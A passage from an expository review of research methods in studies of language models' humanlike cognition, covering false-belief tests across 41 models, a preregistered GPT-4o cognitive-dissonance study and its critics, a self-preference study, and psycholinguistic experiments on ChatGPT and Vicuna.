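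The transparent bag also tests knowledge of physical objects. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story in small steps to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. According to a review by Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, many of the errors disappeared when the story made this explicit. A model may therefore fail a false-belief test because it lacks some other ability, as with counting in the analogy dispute.

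### The original study: one model and 613 readers

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked the narrower question of how far exposure to language can go in teaching reasoning about beliefs. Some psychologists think children learn this reasoning partly from language, for instance by hearing verbs such as "know" and "believe". A language model is trained on text, without a body or a social life, so its performance gives some idea of the answer.

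The researchers tested text-davinci-002, an earlier version of GPT-3. They wrote 12 new scenarios, so that the model could not have seen them in training, and made 16 versions of each, or 192 passages. The versions combined four two-way choices:

- whether the character saw the object move;
- whether the last sentence stated a belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the") or implied one ("Sean goes to get the book from the");
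- which location the passage mentioned first;
- which location it mentioned last.

Every passage named each location twice, so respondents could not use the number of mentions to choose an answer. The team preregistered its analyses of both the model and the people.

The team recruited 1,156 people for the human baseline through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person read one passage, completed its last sentence, and answered two questions about where the object really was at the start and at the end. The team excluded 513 people who got either question wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers, and 17 who completed the sentence with some other word, leaving 613.

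Those 613 people were right 82.7% of the time, and the model was right on 74.5% of the passages (143 of 192). The human lead depends on the exclusions. When the researchers dropped only the answers that named neither location, human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the model's.

The researchers had preregistered the exclusions, but not this alternative analysis. They point out that three quarters of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither location, which suggests inattention. But the checking questions test memory and comprehension as well as attention, so the exclusions may also have removed people who were trying but found the story hard. The researchers did not filter the model's responses this way, and it answered both questions correctly for 86% of items. The 82.7% is best read as the accuracy of people who had followed the story.

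### Scoring a passage by log-odds

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The researchers gave the model a passage up to the missing word and recorded the probabilities of the two locations. They then took the logarithm of each probability and subtracted:

Log-odds = log p(start location) − log p(end location)

For Sean's book, the start location is the box and the end location is the basket. The result is positive if the model gives "box" a higher probability than "basket", and negative if it gives "box" a lower one. When a location has several tokens, the researchers add up their log probabilities.

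The table shows invented figures for two models.

| Model and version | p(box) | p(basket) | Log-odds | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, false belief | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 | Yes |
| Model A, true belief | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.29 | Yes |
| Model B, false belief | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 | Yes |
| Model B, true belief | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 | No |

Model B gets the true-belief version wrong, since it still favours the box. But its log-odds fall by about 1 when Sean sees the move, so the change in the story affected its output. Trott and colleagues call this sensitivity to the character's knowledge and measure it separately from accuracy.

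To test for sensitivity, they fitted two statistical models to the log-odds from all 192 passages. Both allowed for the wording of the last sentence and the order in which the passage mentioned the locations, but only one included whether the character had seen the move. Adding that factor improved the fit by far more than chance would explain (p < 0.001), so text-davinci-002 was sensitive. The method uses probabilities directly and needs no repeated runs, so the run-to-run term in the earlier variance formula drops out, and precision depends heavily on having only 12 scenarios. Taking text-davinci-002's most likely next word as its answer gave a similar accuracy, 73.4%.

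The second preregistered question was whether the model's probabilities could account for the human answers. The team predicted each person's answer from the model's log-odds for the same passage, then added whether the character had seen the move. This addition improved the prediction substantially, so the log-odds did not contain everything that influenced people. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language can produce some sensitivity to false beliefs, but less than people have.

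They based that conclusion mainly on one model, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed. They estimate that GPT-3's training text contained more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

### The same passages on 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the replication on 41 open-weight models. The models came from five families, or sets of related models from one developer: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. Twenty-one were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests.

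The researchers reused the 192 passages, the log-odds method and the answers of the original 613 people. The study is a direct replication for the models but provides no new evidence about people, so the question about the original exclusions also applies to the new comparison. The 2026 paper does not mention preregistration, although its main analyses largely follow those the team preregistered for the first study.

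After a correction for 41 tests, 14 models (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew, all in the expected direction. The 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 had the best accuracy, 74.5%, which matches the withdrawn OpenAI model and is about eight points below the human score of 82.7%. The average over all 41 models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% that comes from always naming the same location.

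None of the 41 models accounted for the human effect. For every model, whether the character had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after controlling for the model's log-odds. The gap between false-belief and true-belief answers was also much larger in people than in any model.

The original finding of significant sensitivity recurred in 14 of the 41 models. A team that tested one of the 41 at random, using the same threshold, would have had about a two-in-three chance of not finding it. The other 27 models may still be somewhat sensitive, since a test with 12 scenarios and a strict correction can miss a weak effect. All 41 models fell short of the human baseline.

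### Testing the effect of size

Testing 41 models instead of one let the researchers relate accuracy to the number of parameters, the amount of training text and whether the developer had used instruction tuning. Only the number of parameters had a significant effect, with each tenfold increase associated with a gain of about eight percentage points. Together, the three features explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. The largest models were not the most accurate, and the top score came from models less than half the size of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

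Larger models also predicted human answers better. The best model explained 26% of the variation in people's answers across items. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, because each of the 192 passages had only about three readers (613 people in total).

### A prediction about the verb "thinks"

In the original study, the OpenAI model was more likely to name the old location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the", but the team did not pursue this pattern at the time. The difference may arise because "thinks" can hint that the belief is false. Someone who says "John thinks the shop is open" often suspects that it is closed, while someone who says "John knows the shop is open" accepts that it is open.

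Trott and colleagues tested for the pattern in the new models and then in people. On average, the 41 models leaned towards the old location after "thinks", and the larger ones did so more strongly. The 613 people showed the same tendency, and the size of their effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects.

The effect of what the character saw on people's answers falls outside the range of the models' effects, while the effect of "thinks" falls in the middle of that range. The researchers infer that patterns in language could in principle produce the full human effect of "thinks", but that these models don't show how such patterns could explain the way people track what a character knows. They suggest that a reader can pick up the hint in "thinks" from how people use the word. Following Sean's knowledge may require a representation of the whole situation. A comparison with one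 model could not have shown this contrast, because it would have given no range to compare the human results with.

The evidence for the verb itself is weaker, because the two endings differ in more than the verb. One describes a belief and the other an action, and a sentence about getting a book from somewhere may draw attention to where the book really is. To isolate "thinks", researchers would need to compare it with other verbs in the same sentence. The human data were also several years old when the team tested the prediction, so a preregistered study with new readers would be a harder test.

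### How far the 41 models represent others

The 41 models are not a random sample, so the 34% does not estimate the share of all language models that are sensitive to false beliefs. The figure would probably have been lower with more small models and higher with more large ones. The 49th percentile for the verb effect depends on the selection in the same way.

The models are not independent of one another either. Members of a family usually share a training method, and many in this sample come in pairs, with and without instruction tuning. When the researchers compared log-odds across all the passages, the models clustered strongly by family. If models in the same family shared half their variance, the design effect described earlier implies that 41 models in five families would provide roughly as much information as nine unrelated ones. The reported regression on size treats the models as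 independent observations, so its p-value is probably too small. It is still plausible that larger models generally do better, since the 2022 study found this among versions of GPT-3.

Most of the 41 models were modest in size, so the team also ran seven larger or differently built models through an online service, including 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge. Their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none beat the best of the smaller models, and none accounted for the human effect. This result is not directly comparable with the finding that 14 of the 41 models were sensitive, because the correction for seven tests is less strict than for 41, and some of the seven might not have passed the stricter one.

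Completing a sentence may also be an unnatural task for a model trained to answer questions, so the researchers put the passages to the 21 instruction-tuned models as questions, such as where David thinks the wine is. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

These checks make it unlikely that the gap comes only from small models or an awkward format, but they do not cover the strongest current systems. The sampled models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the team excluded proprietary ones because their developers disclose too little about training for a test of what language alone can teach. GPT-4 was already near the maximum on the simpler stories Strachan and colleagues used in 2023. The results therefore do not show that language models in general have failed to exceed 82.7%.

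Contamination is also harder to rule out than it was in 2022. The team wrote new passages, but the materials had been online for some time before developers trained several of the 41 models. Contamination would inflate a model's score, though, so it can't explain why all 41 fell short of people.

### Whether passing shows reasoning about minds

Kosinski had argued from his results that either models that pass the tests have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people. Ullman rejected this choice, arguing that people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour, so a test can be valid for children and still be poor evidence about a machine. For example, a recorded voice that says "have a nice day" when a door opens is not being friendly, although a person who says the same words may be.

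Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to whether researchers are asking if a model gives the same answers as people or if it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They observe that positive claims mostly rest on matching answers, while negative ones use altered stories to argue that the computation differs. Both kinds of claim can be right. They compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal that touches a mark on its own forehead seems to recognise its reflection. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass, but we would learn nothing from this about how people recognise themselves.

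They also criticize the altered stories, because a contrived example may demand more general reasoning and so measure less of the intended ability. This fits the finding that people failed half of the alterations. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), replying to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and building a case from several kinds of evidence, as researchers do with animals.

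Trott and colleagues' log-odds describe only the models' answers, so they can't settle how the models compute them. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland looked inside Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, which belong to two of the model families in the replication. They wanted to know whether the models have machinery specifically for beliefs or use something more general.

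The researchers wrote three kinds of problem with the same structure. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would look for it. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The third is a short Python program that copies a list and then changes the original. The copy keeps the old values, just as Alice keeps her old belief. Each problem also has a version in which the belief, photograph or variable is up to date.

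The researchers studied Qwen's 1,920 attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They took each head's output on one problem, inserted it while the model was processing a matched problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. One group of heads, around layers 29 to 35 of 48, responded to whether a belief was out of date. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer.

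Largely the same heads did this work for all three kinds of problem. Across heads, the effects on belief problems correlated at 0.76 with the effects on photograph problems and at 0.90 with those on code problems. The researchers then measured how the heads' activity differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added this difference as a signal while Qwen answered questions about beliefs. It shifted the answers slightly more than the equivalent signal from belief stories did. The signal from code had 75% of the effect of the belief signal. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, with the belief signal having only 36% of the code signal's effect on code problems.

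These results are evidence against the idea that the models had merely memorised false-belief stories, because Python programs look almost nothing like such stories. The models appear to check whether stored information still matches the current facts, and they do this for beliefs, photographs and variables alike. The results therefore give no sign of a mechanism specific to minds. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence of a specialised mechanism, although some dispute it.

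The finding means that success on the classic task is weak evidence for a separate ability to reason about minds. The models' answers can still be correct and useful, because a general mechanism can also predict what people will do. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out belief-specific circuits elsewhere in the models. They used only three story templates and one program template, and they have not tested stories in which a character's belief changes several times or concerns another character's belief.

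## Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o: a preregistered result and its critics

The human effect is itself in doubt for cognitive dissonance, whereas few people doubted that adults could do the tasks in the studies of analogies and false beliefs. In 2025, a team of psychologists reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated Vladimir Putin differently after writing an essay about him, and that the change was larger when the prompt offered a choice of essay. They called the pattern humanlike. A few months earlier, the largest experiment of this kind on people had found no significant effect of choice.

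### The experiment in people

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that conflict among a person's beliefs, attitudes and actions causes discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance. He argued that people often relieve it by changing an attitude. Researchers commonly test this with induced-compliance experiments, in which participants argue for something they oppose and then state their own opinion.

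Many published experiments have reported that people who write an argument for a position they oppose move towards that position. For example, someone who opposes single-payer healthcare might oppose it less after writing an argument for it to help a researcher, even though doing a favour is no reason to change their opinion.

Researchers vary choice through the instructions. In the high-choice condition, they tell participants that they may argue either side, but that essays for one side would be more useful. In the low-choice condition, they assign the side. According to the theory, people assigned a side can attribute the essay to the instructions, so they have no conflict to resolve. People who believe they chose freely can't do this, so their attitudes should change more. A difference between the two conditions would be hard to explain by the arguments alone, because both groups have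 written the same kind of essay.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapted this experiment for GPT-4o. Its subtitle used the broader term "cognitive consistency" in the preprint, but "cognitive dissonance" in the version published in the journal *PNAS*.

In the first study, researchers ran 150 prompts through ChatGPT's web page in October 2024, with its memory feature turned off. GPT-4o wrote 50 positive essays about Putin, 50 negative ones and, as a control, 50 essays about the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, the researchers asked for about 600 words on whether he is a good or a bad leader. They told the model that it could choose freely, but that they already had some essays of one kind and needed more of the other.

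The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked the model for its true perceptions of Putin, not based on the essay. It rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another. They combined the four ratings into one standardised score, with 0 as the average of all runs and 1 as one standard deviation above it. Compared with the control, the positive essay raised the score (d = 2.16) and the negative essay lowered it (d = 1.80).

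The second study had 900 runs, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the free-choice prompt. The other half used a prompt that required a particular essay and ended with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table gives the average scores, each essay's effect size relative to its own control, and the direct difference between choice and no choice.

| Essay | Score, no choice | d against control | Score, choice | d against control | Direct effect of choice (d) |
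|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.846 | 2.01 | 1.241 | 2.75 | 0.98 |
| Control | −0.100 | – | 0.005 | – | – |
| Negative | −0.913 | 1.37 | −1.081 | 1.83 | 0.25 |

Most of the shift occurred even when GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write. The positive essay raised the score by 0.95 when the researchers ordered it and by 1.24 when they offered a choice. The negative essay lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. Choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions. On the classic account of dissonance, writing an essay under orders should change attitudes little or not at all, and Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that their no-choice result is unusual by human standards.

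The direct effect of choice for negative essays is the weakest of these results. GPT-4o sometimes described Putin in words that implied a rating of 2.5 and then gave the number 3.5. The researchers scored the words and the numbers separately and used a combined score for their main analysis. The direct effect was significant for the combined score (p = 0.03) and for the words (p = 0.015), but not for the numbers (p = 0.07).

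Lehr and colleagues attribute the weakness to the choice prompts' general tendency to raise ratings slightly, even in the control condition, which widens the gap for positive essays and narrows it for negative ones. When they compared each essay with its own control, choice had a significant effect in both directions, whichever way they scored the answers.

### Why the researchers think choice rules out carry-over

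A language model generates each word based on the preceding text, which it holds in its context window. After 600 words of praise for Putin, more praise may simply be a likely continuation. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect and accept that it could explain the first study's results. They think it may also explain the large shifts in the no-choice condition.

They argue that the essay's tone alone cannot explain the additional effect of choice. If only the tone carried over, a positive essay should raise the ratings by the same amount whether or not the model had "chosen" to write it. They had predicted that choice would make no difference to a machine. To check whether the choice prompts had produced more persuasive essays, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for Claude's ratings hardly changed the effect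 of choice.

They conclude from this that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self. They think it most likely mimics a human pattern it absorbed from language, and they do not mean that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

The argument rules out carry-over from the essay alone, but the instruction also stays in the context window when the model gives its ratings. In ordinary writing, someone who praised a politician under orders is less likely to express sincere admiration afterwards than someone who volunteered. A model that had learned this pattern would give more moderate ratings after "I insist", even if it had no representation of itself. The finding that its answers are sensitive to choice could therefore be correct even if the selfhood interpretation is wrong.

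The two prompts also differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The free-choice prompt mentions both opinions of Putin and asks for a case that he is "either a good or a bad leader". The other prompt asks for one opinion, repeats the request and is much more forceful. A variation test could give the order politely, or offer a choice without mentioning what the researchers need. If the effect of choice persisted across such changes, tone and incidental wording would be less plausible explanations.

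### The commentary and the reply

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a commentary published in *PNAS* in August 2025, Cummins, Elson and Hussey first object to how Lehr and colleagues framed the alternative explanations. Everything in a prompt, including an offer of choice, affects a model through its context window, so an effect of choice is a context effect, and the question is why it occurs. Models also respond strongly to arbitrary details such as formatting, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the choice result is of a different kind.

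Their other objection concerns authorship, because in a dissonance experiment it matters that the participant wrote the essay. Cummins and colleagues repeated the first Putin study three times with the original prompts, but varied across conditions whether the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it in a message. They used the chat page for one experiment and OpenAI's programming interface for another. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single text that labelled each part as the model's or the user's.

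The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in every condition, including those in which the user supplied all the text. The conditions in which the model wrote its own essay also replicated the original shift. The commentary does not mention preregistration.

This is good evidence that the shift in the first study does not require the model to have written anything. Authorship could still matter, because the shift could occur with and without it but differ in size. None of the three experiments compared a free choice with an order, so they don't test the choice result. Cummins and colleagues' only objection to that result is their general argument about prompts, which gives a reason to doubt the interpretation. They would need a different experiment to show that the effect comes from some irrelevant detail.

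In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) restated their findings of a shift after the essay and a larger shift after a choice. They denied treating the model as a person, noting that they had written of mimicry and denied sentience in the original paper. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. The reply's abstract does not describe the experiments or their results.

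Two results could answer the commentary. One is that an essay shifts the ratings more when the model wrote it than when the user supplied the same text. The other is that choice enlarges the shift only for essays the model wrote. The second result would be harder to explain by the tone of the text, because the context window would contain the same essay and the same offer of choice whether the model or the user supplied the essay.

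### The same experiment with 4,898 people

Lehr and colleagues tested no people. They relied on earlier research for the human side of the comparison, and they describe attitude change after such essays as well replicated. A much larger human study had appeared in late 2024. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and colleagues, 2024), a registered report, recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries.

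The study was modeled on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each of three conditions. In the new version, participants wrote an essay against their own view with high choice, wrote one with low choice, or wrote a neutral essay with high choice. Attitudes after the high-choice and low-choice essays did not differ significantly. But people who had argued against their own view reported attitudes closer to the position they had argued than people who had written the neutral essay did. Excluding different participants or measuring attitudes in other ways did not change this pattern.

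After exclusions, the main analysis had about 1,274 people per condition. If we ignore differences among laboratories, a comparison of two groups that large has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.11. If this procedure produced even a modest effect of choice in people, the study should have found it.

In *When Replication Fails*, a commentary by members of the replication team, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) say that the null result does not disprove the theory of cognitive dissonance. They tested one procedure, and a flaw in its design would have affected all 39 laboratories. The theory also has support from other kinds of experiment, which they did not repeat.

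Critics of the replication think it was flawed. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who also co-wrote the GPT-4o study, and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that people in the low-choice condition rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, they might have experienced dissonance too, and the two conditions would then have produced similar attitudes. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among people who wrote against their own view, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

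Sleegers and colleagues accept that these points justify some scepticism about their result. But they reply that nine earlier studies reported even higher feelings of freedom in the low-choice condition and were still interpreted by their researchers as support for the theory. The reanalysis was exploratory and correlational, so other factors could explain its findings. For instance, people with strong opinions may both feel less free when writing against those opinions and be less likely to change them.

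The earlier literature doesn't establish whether choice has an effect either. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 studies that used this kind of essay and manipulated choice. The median study had 13.5 people per condition, and none was preregistered. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology (d = 0.43), a study needs 86 people per condition, and no earlier study had that many. With samples this small and no protection against selective reporting, many positive results are still weak evidence. Sleegers and colleagues conclude that the effect of choice is at least not reliable, even in a large study whose design experts had approved.

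### What "humanlike" means when the human effect is in doubt

The studies can be compared on the two parts of the claim.

| Study | Does the essay shift the rating? | Does choice enlarge the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o | Yes | Yes, by about a third |
| Cummins and colleagues, three variations of the first study | Yes, even when the user supplied the essay | Not tested |
| Vaidis and colleagues, 4,898 people | Yes | No significant difference |

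GPT-4o matches the people in the large replication on the first part, the shift itself. But people might shift for reasons other than dissonance, such as having just thought of new arguments, so this match is weak evidence for dissonance in the model. The effect of choice was supposed to provide stronger evidence, and GPT-4o differs from the people on that effect.

If the critics of the replication are right, choice does affect how people respond, and GPT-4o's answers follow a real human tendency. If the null result reflects how people generally behave, GPT-4o shows an effect that people don't, and it matches textbook descriptions of people better than it matches the participants in the 39 laboratories. Contamination could produce that result, because the training text of a large model very probably includes accounts of dissonance experiments and the expected role of choice. The Putin prompts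 closely follow the standard instructions for such experiments, so they would be a poor way to rule out contamination.

The preprint of the GPT-4o study does not address this problem. It cites one of the critical commentaries on the 39-laboratory study in support of the effect of choice, but does not cite the study itself.

Another difference is that GPT-4o's ratings moved in both directions. Dissonance should arise only when an essay conflicts with the writer's attitude. If the model's answers already leaned against Putin, the negative essay would not have conflicted with them, yet it still lowered the ratings. This result could fit self-perception theory, a rival account in which people infer their attitudes from their actions, or simple carry-over from the essay.

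The size of the effects adds little to the comparison with humans, because a d based on runs of one model is hard to compare with one based on people. Lehr and colleagues report a d of 4.18 between positive and negative essays in the choice condition, which they note is far larger than anything in human research.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, shows how misleading the effect size d can be. GPT-4o rated a job candidate on seven-point scales, and the average rating was 5.17 when the candidate praised ChatGPT and 4.98 when the candidate praised Google's Gemini. The gap is less than a fifth of a point, but d was 0.76 because the model's ratings hardly varied. The researchers note that models tend to use only a small part of such scales.

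### What preregistration secured

Lehr and colleagues' second study is the most carefully controlled study of models in this dispute. They registered it on 21 October 2024 and began collecting data the next day. The plan fixed the six conditions and the number of runs, so they could not stop when the results looked favourable or leave out a condition that did not fit. They also predicted that choice would have no effect, which makes it less likely that they steered the analysis towards finding one.

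The researchers noticed in pilot work that GPT-4o's opinion of Putin varied from day to day and between accounts. They always ran one conversation from each condition together, on the same day and in the same account, so that this variation could not favour one condition.

Preregistration gave weaker protection elsewhere. The paper describes both studies as preregistered, but the researchers collected the data for the first one before registering the plan, though they say they did not examine the data until afterwards. The plan also had no rule for answers in which the words and the numbers disagreed, so the researchers chose one after seeing the problem. They openly reported all three versions of the results.

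Although the study was preregistered, all 900 runs used one model and concerned one politician, and each condition had only one wording. Compared with the controls, choice increased the effect of the positive essay by 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.075 from variation between runs. If equally reasonable wordings of the choice and no-choice prompts changed that 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.13, the full standard error would be about 0.15, and the effect would no longer be significant. The study can't show whether wording matters that much, because it never varied the wording within a condition.

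The essay's subject may also matter. People have written a great deal about Putin, mostly with strong opinions. A model's ratings of an obscure official or a tax proposal might change more after it writes an essay, or might respond differently to being offered a choice.

### Other models and other wordings

Several later studies apply the idea of dissonance to other models, but they measure different things. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, tested several proprietary and open models for self-contradiction. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models with conflicting evidence on 12 health claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. The models differed considerably in how easily they changed position, although none moved much towards clearly false claims. If models vary this much in their susceptibility to evidence,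 the effect of an essay may also vary between them.

Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, came closer to the classic experiments. They used Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, to play participants with invented personalities and memories. In one simulation, the participant turned pegs for half an hour and then received a small payment to tell someone that the task was enjoyable. When Gemma 2 simply played the participant, attitudes did not change in any of the experiments. Attitudes did change when the researchers added a series of theory-based questions that led the simulated person to look for conflicts and resolve them.

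These simulations are not evidence that models show dissonance on their own, because the researchers built the theory into the questions and adjusted the set-up by hand until the expected results were stable. In early versions, for example, all the participants were in the same place, such as a local café, just before their laboratory appointment, which caused unintended conflicts for some of the invented personalities. Matyas and colleagues regard this adjustment as part of their method, because it shows what a vague theory leaves unstated. But in a test of whether the effect exists, it would give researchers far too much freedom. Plain Gemma 2 showed no change, while GPT-4o showed large shifts, but the task, the model and the use of invented characters all differed.

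*Extreme Self-Preference* is a better example of how to test a claim about a model's "self". It reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model received a list of words such as "love" and "hate" and wrote one of two names, for instance GPT or Gemini, after each. A model with no preference would favour its own name in 50% of pairings. On the ChatGPT web page, GPT-4o favoured itself in 90% of pairings against Claude and 98% against Gemini.

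The researchers then repeated the test through OpenAI's programming interface, with three times as many runs, and the preference disappeared, with figures of 51% and 53%. They suspected that the web page, unlike the programming interface, gave the model a hidden instruction saying that it was ChatGPT. When they added one line with this information, the preference returned, at 91% and 94%. When they told GPT-4o that it was the rival model, it favoured its real name in fewer than 1% of pairings.

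They then varied the wording to test different explanations. If merely mentioning a name made it attractive, "You are not ChatGPT" should have worked as well as "You are ChatGPT", but it often increased the preference for the other model. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased reduced GPT-4o's preference only slightly. The pattern also appeared with an invented model called Kingo and in four families of open-weight models. The result for Gemini was less clear, since its preference for itself over GPT fell to about chance under a false identity but did not reverse.

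The Putin study was preregistered, which is an advantage over the self-preference study, whose main article does not mention preregistration. But the self-preference result is much harder to attribute to one phrase or one product, because the study used a variety of models and wordings. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji take the failure of the neutrality instruction as evidence against role-playing, but a model might keep playing an assigned role even when asked to be fair.

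The failed replication through the API is also relevant to the Putin experiments, which used the web page. In the word task, a hidden line about the model's identity had completely changed GPT-4o's answers. Cummins and colleagues found that the essay still shifted ratings through the API, but they did not test whether the effect of choice also appeared there.

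## Language use and grammar: the same question measured in two ways

The Putin study tested one effect on one model. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) reported twelve preregistered experiments from psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language. They ran the experiments on ChatGPT between December 2022 and February 2023, and later on Vicuna, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters. Separately, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI's models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One group had asked the models directly, and the other had compared the probabilities the models gave to the sentences.

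### Twelve experiments on ChatGPT and Vicuna

When a word has several meanings, people tend to think of the one they came across most recently. Cai and colleagues tested this in models by giving them a list of 44 sentences, which might include "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm". Later they asked for a word associated with "post" and checked whether the answer fitted the job meaning (as "work" does) or the mail meaning. Across all the words tested, ChatGPT gave the recently used meaning 53% of the time, against 33% when the list had no related sentence. When the sentence used a synonym, such as "job" for "post", the figure was 38%, so the topic alone explains little of the effect.

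Another experiment used sentences that make no sense if read literally, such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Readers often assume that the writer left out "to" and that the daughter received the candle. They make this kind of correction less often for "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", where they would have to assume that the writer added "to" by mistake. ChatGPT corrected the first kind of sentence 92% of the time and the second kind 56%, a much larger difference than people show.

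In a third, each model read "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle" and answered a question about who had the rifle. If the story has mentioned two poachers, people are more likely to read "with a rifle" as describing one of them. The number of poachers did not affect either model's answers.

The table gives the two percentages that matter most in each experiment. "No" marks the results that the researchers did not count as humanlike.

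| Experiment | Percentages compared | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and shape | "Round" for round-sounding v spiky-sounding invented words | 79 v 49 | 38 v 32 |
| Sound and gender | "She" for invented names ending in a vowel v a consonant | 71 v 25 | 40 v 2 |
| Word length | Shorter word ("math") when predictable v not | 26 v 20 (no) | 31 v 31 (no) |
| Recent word meaning | Meaning recently used v not | 53 v 33 | 32 v 15 |
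| Recent sentence structure | A structure after the same v another structure | 71 v 58 | 81 v 51 |
| Ambiguous phrase | Poacher has the rifle, with two poachers v one | 6 v 6 (no) | 37 v 36 (no) |
| Implausible sentences | Repair of a missing v an added "to" | 92 v 56 | 54 v 47 (no) |
| Overlooked errors | Error noticed when the wrong word is distant v close in meaning | 17 v 13 | 1.7 v 2.2 (no) |
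| Cause implied by a verb | Object as cause after "feared" v "scared" | 95 v 0 | 89 v 1 |
| Inferences | Inference that links two facts v extends one | 51 v 26 | 25 v 20 (no) |
| Meaning by dialect | American meaning for an American v British user | 46 v 36 | 62 v 33 |
| Word choice by dialect | American word for an American v British user | 93 v 91 | 88 v 65 |

ChatGPT showed the human pattern in ten experiments and Vicuna in seven. These totals don't reflect effect size, so a two-point gap in word choice counts as much as a 95-point gap for implied causes. They also depend on significance tests, so Vicuna's six-point gap for sound and shape counts as humanlike, but ChatGPT's six-point gap for word length does not (p = 0.10).

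Cai and colleagues compared the models with published human results instead of testing people, and they sometimes changed the materials. The study therefore supports claims about the direction of an effect better than claims about its size. To check for contamination, they repeated the analysis without the items that the original papers had printed as examples. Most results stayed the same, but ChatGPT's result for overlooked errors was no longer significant, and Vicuna's use of context in the rifle sentences became significant. The registered plan did not include these checks.

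### Many trials in a session, or one

Each item was run 1,000 times with each model. ChatGPT went through many trials in each session, as a human participant would, partly because sessions were hard to obtain at the time. Vicuna received the instructions and only one target trial per session.

In a long session, earlier answers can affect later ones. ChatGPT judged 20 invented words one after another, so its answer to "takete" could depend on what it had said about "maluma". Vicuna had no earlier answers to compare with. Answers from the same session are also not independent, and you can't tell this from the number of runs.

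The session design therefore varies with the model, as do the means of access (ChatGPT's web page and Vicuna's programming interface) and the filler trials, which only ChatGPT received. For Vicuna, the researchers also removed "dangerous" from the rifle sentences, because the adjective might have identified the poacher. Cai and colleagues attribute Vicuna's lower total to its smaller size and different training, which is plausible, but the procedure could also have contributed. Running Vicuna in long sessions would help separate these explanations. Until then, the best-supported findings are the seven patterns that both models showed, since these appeared under both procedures.

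*HLB* (2024) turned ten of the experiments into a benchmark for 20 models and found that the models also differed in how humanlike their language use was.

### Asking whether a sentence is correct

The rifle experiment also exposed a weakness of yes-or-no questions. Vicuna said yes 97% of the time when asked whether the hunter used a rifle, and 72% of the time when asked whether the poacher had one. It may have accepted both readings, or it may have been biased towards answering "yes". Cai and colleagues cite earlier evidence of such a bias from the study that began the grammar dispute.

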